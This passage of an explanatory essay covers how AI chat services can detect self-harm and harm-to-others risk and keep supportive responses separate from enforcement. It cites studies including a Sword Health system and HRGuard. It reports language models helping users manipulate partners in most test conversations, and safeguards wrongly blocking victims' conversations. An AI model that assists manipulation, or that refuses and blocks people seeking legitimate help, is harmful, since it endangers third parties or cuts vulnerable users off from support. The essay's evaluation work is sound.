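A flag that is right 12% of the time is more than reliable enough to justify a helpline notice, but far too unreliable to justify a suspension. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, explain how to express this as a "net benefit", which is the number of correct flags minus *C*/*B* times the number of false ones.

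For the helpline notice, this gives the classifier a score of 1,350 − 9,985/199, or about 1,300. That is much better than showing no notices, which scores 0, or showing one to all million users, which scores about −3,500 because nearly a million people would get a notice they didn't need.

Suppose a different classifier detects serious violations, which are just as rare, with the same accuracy. Suspending the people it flags scores 1,350 − 9,985, or −8,635, so the company would do less harm by suspending nobody.

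*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues for judging the usefulness of a model for rare events by its net benefit rather than by the share of its flags that are correct. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of American primary care that supports this. At 95% specificity, safety planning with follow-up phone calls was worth its cost even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the required share was 1.7%.

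With a billion users a week, the classifier in the example would raise more than 11 million flags, which makes human review harder to justify. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Most flags therefore need another automated check before they reach a person.

### A system with a second check

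*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a system with a check of this kind. It comes from Sword Health, the company behind MindGuard, which also funded the study. The system works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each user message together with the earlier conversation and labels it "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others". Its developers tuned it to miss as few dangers as possible.
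2. A larger language model, GPT-5-chat, checks every flag. It dismisses figures of speech, academic questions and accounts of past events with no sign of current danger.
3. If the larger model confirms the danger, the chatbot receives instructions for that kind of danger before it replies. It should acknowledge what the user said, express concern, give crisis contacts if the danger is close and keep talking. If the message is ambiguous, it should ask a question first.

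The researchers tested the first two steps on single messages from two public datasets. On NVIDIA's Aegis messages, the second check cut the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while the share of real cases found fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On the Reddit posts in *CRADLE Bench*, the false-alarm rate fell only from 7.5% to 5.9%, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of text.

#### Results in longer conversations

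For the main test, a language model played 200 invented patients, whose stories the researchers had adapted from *CRADLE Bench*. The patients talked to GPT-5-chat or to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. When the system first confirmed a danger, the researchers continued the conversation in two versions, one with the safety instructions and one without. Five psychologists rated the results without knowing that they were comparing two versions.

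| Estimated share of responses | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat: appropriate | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5-chat: too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B: appropriate | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B: too weak | 63.9% | 4.3% |

The improvement for Qwen is large and clear. The improvement for GPT-5-chat is probably between 7 and 50 percentage points, so it could be modest. Excessive responses, such as recommending emergency help for a mild concern, became only slightly more common, and the difference could be due to chance. The psychologists also found no clear sign that the safety instructions damaged the chatbot's rapport with the patient.

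The raters judged responses only in conversations where at least one of them had seen a danger, so the study doesn't show how a user who is not at risk would react to an unnecessary safety response.

Across 400 conversations, the system detected 92% of those that contained a danger and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. In about 35% of the dangerous conversations, it raised its first flag at least one turn after a psychologist had. Even psychologists who saw a danger in the same conversation chose the same turn only 61% of the time.

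No safe conversation got the "self-harm" label, so all of the roughly 20 false alarms must have been for "harm to others". In Sword Health's system, such a mistake leads to an awkward reply. In a general chatbot that sends these flags to a team that can ban users or call the police, it could get a harmless person investigated.

Even the psychologists disagreed about the "harm to others" label. The study counted a conversation as dangerous if at least one psychologist thought so, and by that standard 84% of the flags were right. When the researchers required a majority, this fell to 55%. A therapist may reasonably act on one colleague's concern, but a company shouldn't ban someone on that basis.

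#### Where the system puts victims of abuse

"Harm to others" also covers the abuse or neglect of a child, an older person or a dependent adult, even if the user is the victim. A child who wrote message 4 would therefore get the same label as the person who threatened to kill a partner in message 3.

The chatbot can still separate the two because its instructions include the advice on disclosures of abuse described in the first section. This works as long as only the chatbot uses the label. If a company saved the label to the child's account, the record would suggest that the child was dangerous.

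The conversation test provides little evidence about how the system treats victims, because the researchers rewrote the "harm to others" stories from the point of view of someone who wants to hurt another person. Adding a field for the user's role would be a fairly small change that makes it possible to test for this mistake.

### Counting cross-errors

A system that suspended every suicidal user and sent every would-be attacker a helpline number could get a perfect score for telling safe messages from unsafe ones. Developers therefore need to test the response as well as the flag, and to count two cross-errors:

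- **Enforcement against a user at risk:** of the users at risk who broke no rule, how many received a warning, suspension, ban or police report?
- **Support alone for a dangerous user:** of the users who seriously threatened someone else, how many received only a supportive response?

For users who are both at risk and dangerous, the test should count how many received both responses.

Suppose a test has 100 users who are at risk but broke no rule, and 100 users who threatened someone. System A gives the right response to 90 users in each group and misses the other 20. System B flags all 200, but suspends 10 of the users at risk and sends a helpline number to 10 of the users who made threats. On an ordinary detection test, B would score 100% and A would score 90%. But B gives 10% of each group the response meant for the other, a cross-error rate of 10%, while A makes no such errors. Both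 systems need work, but a safety team that saw only the detection scores would try to improve only A.

Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) come close to this kind of test in *HRGuard*. They wrote 1,000 five-turn conversations about manipulation in relationships, half with a user trying to manipulate someone and half with a possible victim. On average, eight language models without added safeguards helped the manipulators in 79% of their conversations and gave the possible victims protective advice in 86% of theirs. When HRGuard checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, help for manipulators fell to zero and protective advice for possible victims stayed at 86%.

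That result depended on telling HRGuard in advance which users were victims, so that it could skip their conversations. When HRGuard was tested on two models without this information, it wrongly blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of victims' conversations. This is the first cross-error, and a real service would face it all the time because nobody tells it which role a user has. The rates also come from invented conversations and rely mostly on another language model's judgement. When human raters checked that model's judgements about protective advice, they agreed with it only 65% of the time.

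HRGuard also has a useful way of combining evidence from several turns. It adds each turn's risk score to 85% of the previous total, and steps in if a single turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. Three turns that each score 3 would give totals of 3, 5.55 and about 7.7, so HRGuard would step in on the third. A classifier that answers both questions would need a separate total for each, because a user's growing distress shouldn't bring them closer to a ban.

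#### Checking a live service

Invented conversations can't show what happens to real users, so a company also needs to audit its decisions. Clinicians could read a random sample of suspended users' conversations and look for signs of risk, and investigators could read a random sample of the cases that led only to a helpline notice and look for threats.

The samples can be modest in size. If reviewers find no cross-errors in *n* random cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so finding none in 300 cases suggests a rate below 1%. Stamatis and colleagues used this rule to check conversations just below their threshold for review. In 318 such conversations, they found no user at risk who had not received crisis resources, which suggests a rate below about 0.9%. Borderline conversations are a good place to look for missed cases, but a company should also sample conversations with very low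 scores, where a classifier may have missed a whole type of danger.

### Objections to separate labels

A record that someone may be suicidal is extremely sensitive, and a company that stores risk labels separately from rule violations creates a list of vulnerable people. The list could leak, or the company could use it for advertising. Only approved researchers get access to the labelled Reddit posts in *Beyond the Flag*, and they receive post identifiers instead of the text, so people can still withdraw their posts by deleting them. A company could similarly limit access to the people who provide help, delete risk labels after a fixed period and forbid any other use.

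Merged labels don't avoid the privacy problem, though. Marking an account "self-harm violation" reveals much the same information and also records the user as having broken the rules. Storing nothing after showing a helpline notice is more private and is reasonable for most flags. The company needs a lasting record mainly when a person has to review the case or when signs of danger build up over time.

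Critics can also object that AI companies aren't clinics. They can't examine anyone, and most have no duty to provide care after raising an alarm. This is a good reason not to treat a risk label as a diagnosis or use it to force treatment on someone, but a weaker reason not to have the label, because companies already make such judgements. At OpenAI, trained people decide whether a conversation is serious enough to alert a trusted contact. A company also can't stay neutral by declining to judge risk, because it still has to reply to the user. Farinhas and colleagues point out that refusing to engage can itself be a safety failure in mental health support, because it can cut off help and add to a person's shame.

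A message may not reveal what the user intends. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had to describe the user's intent in one sentence, using only the message and without guessing the person's true motives. They could also mark a message as "uncertain safe" or "uncertain harmful". *Calling the Bluff* requires labellers to abstain when there isn't enough context.

A classifier should also be able to return "unclear". The chatbot can then ask the user a question, which often resolves the uncertainty, and the company can hold off on any penalty. Some users will give a vague answer or lie, and more labels won't solve that. But unlike a merged score of 0.6, separate labels show whether the uncertainty is about the user's intent, the danger they are in, or both.

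Users may claim to be in distress to avoid a ban, and if this worked, many people who break the rules would soon learn to do it. With two tracks, the claim leads to help but doesn't remove the violation. Someone who threatens a former partner and then says they are suicidal gets a crisis line number, and a reviewer still reads the threat.

Users would still have some incentive to seem desperate, because a kind reviewer may delay suspending someone who does. If the user is a spammer, the delay means a few more days of spam. If the user is threatening another person, waiting is too dangerous, so the company should restrict the account at once and keep a way for the user to reach help.
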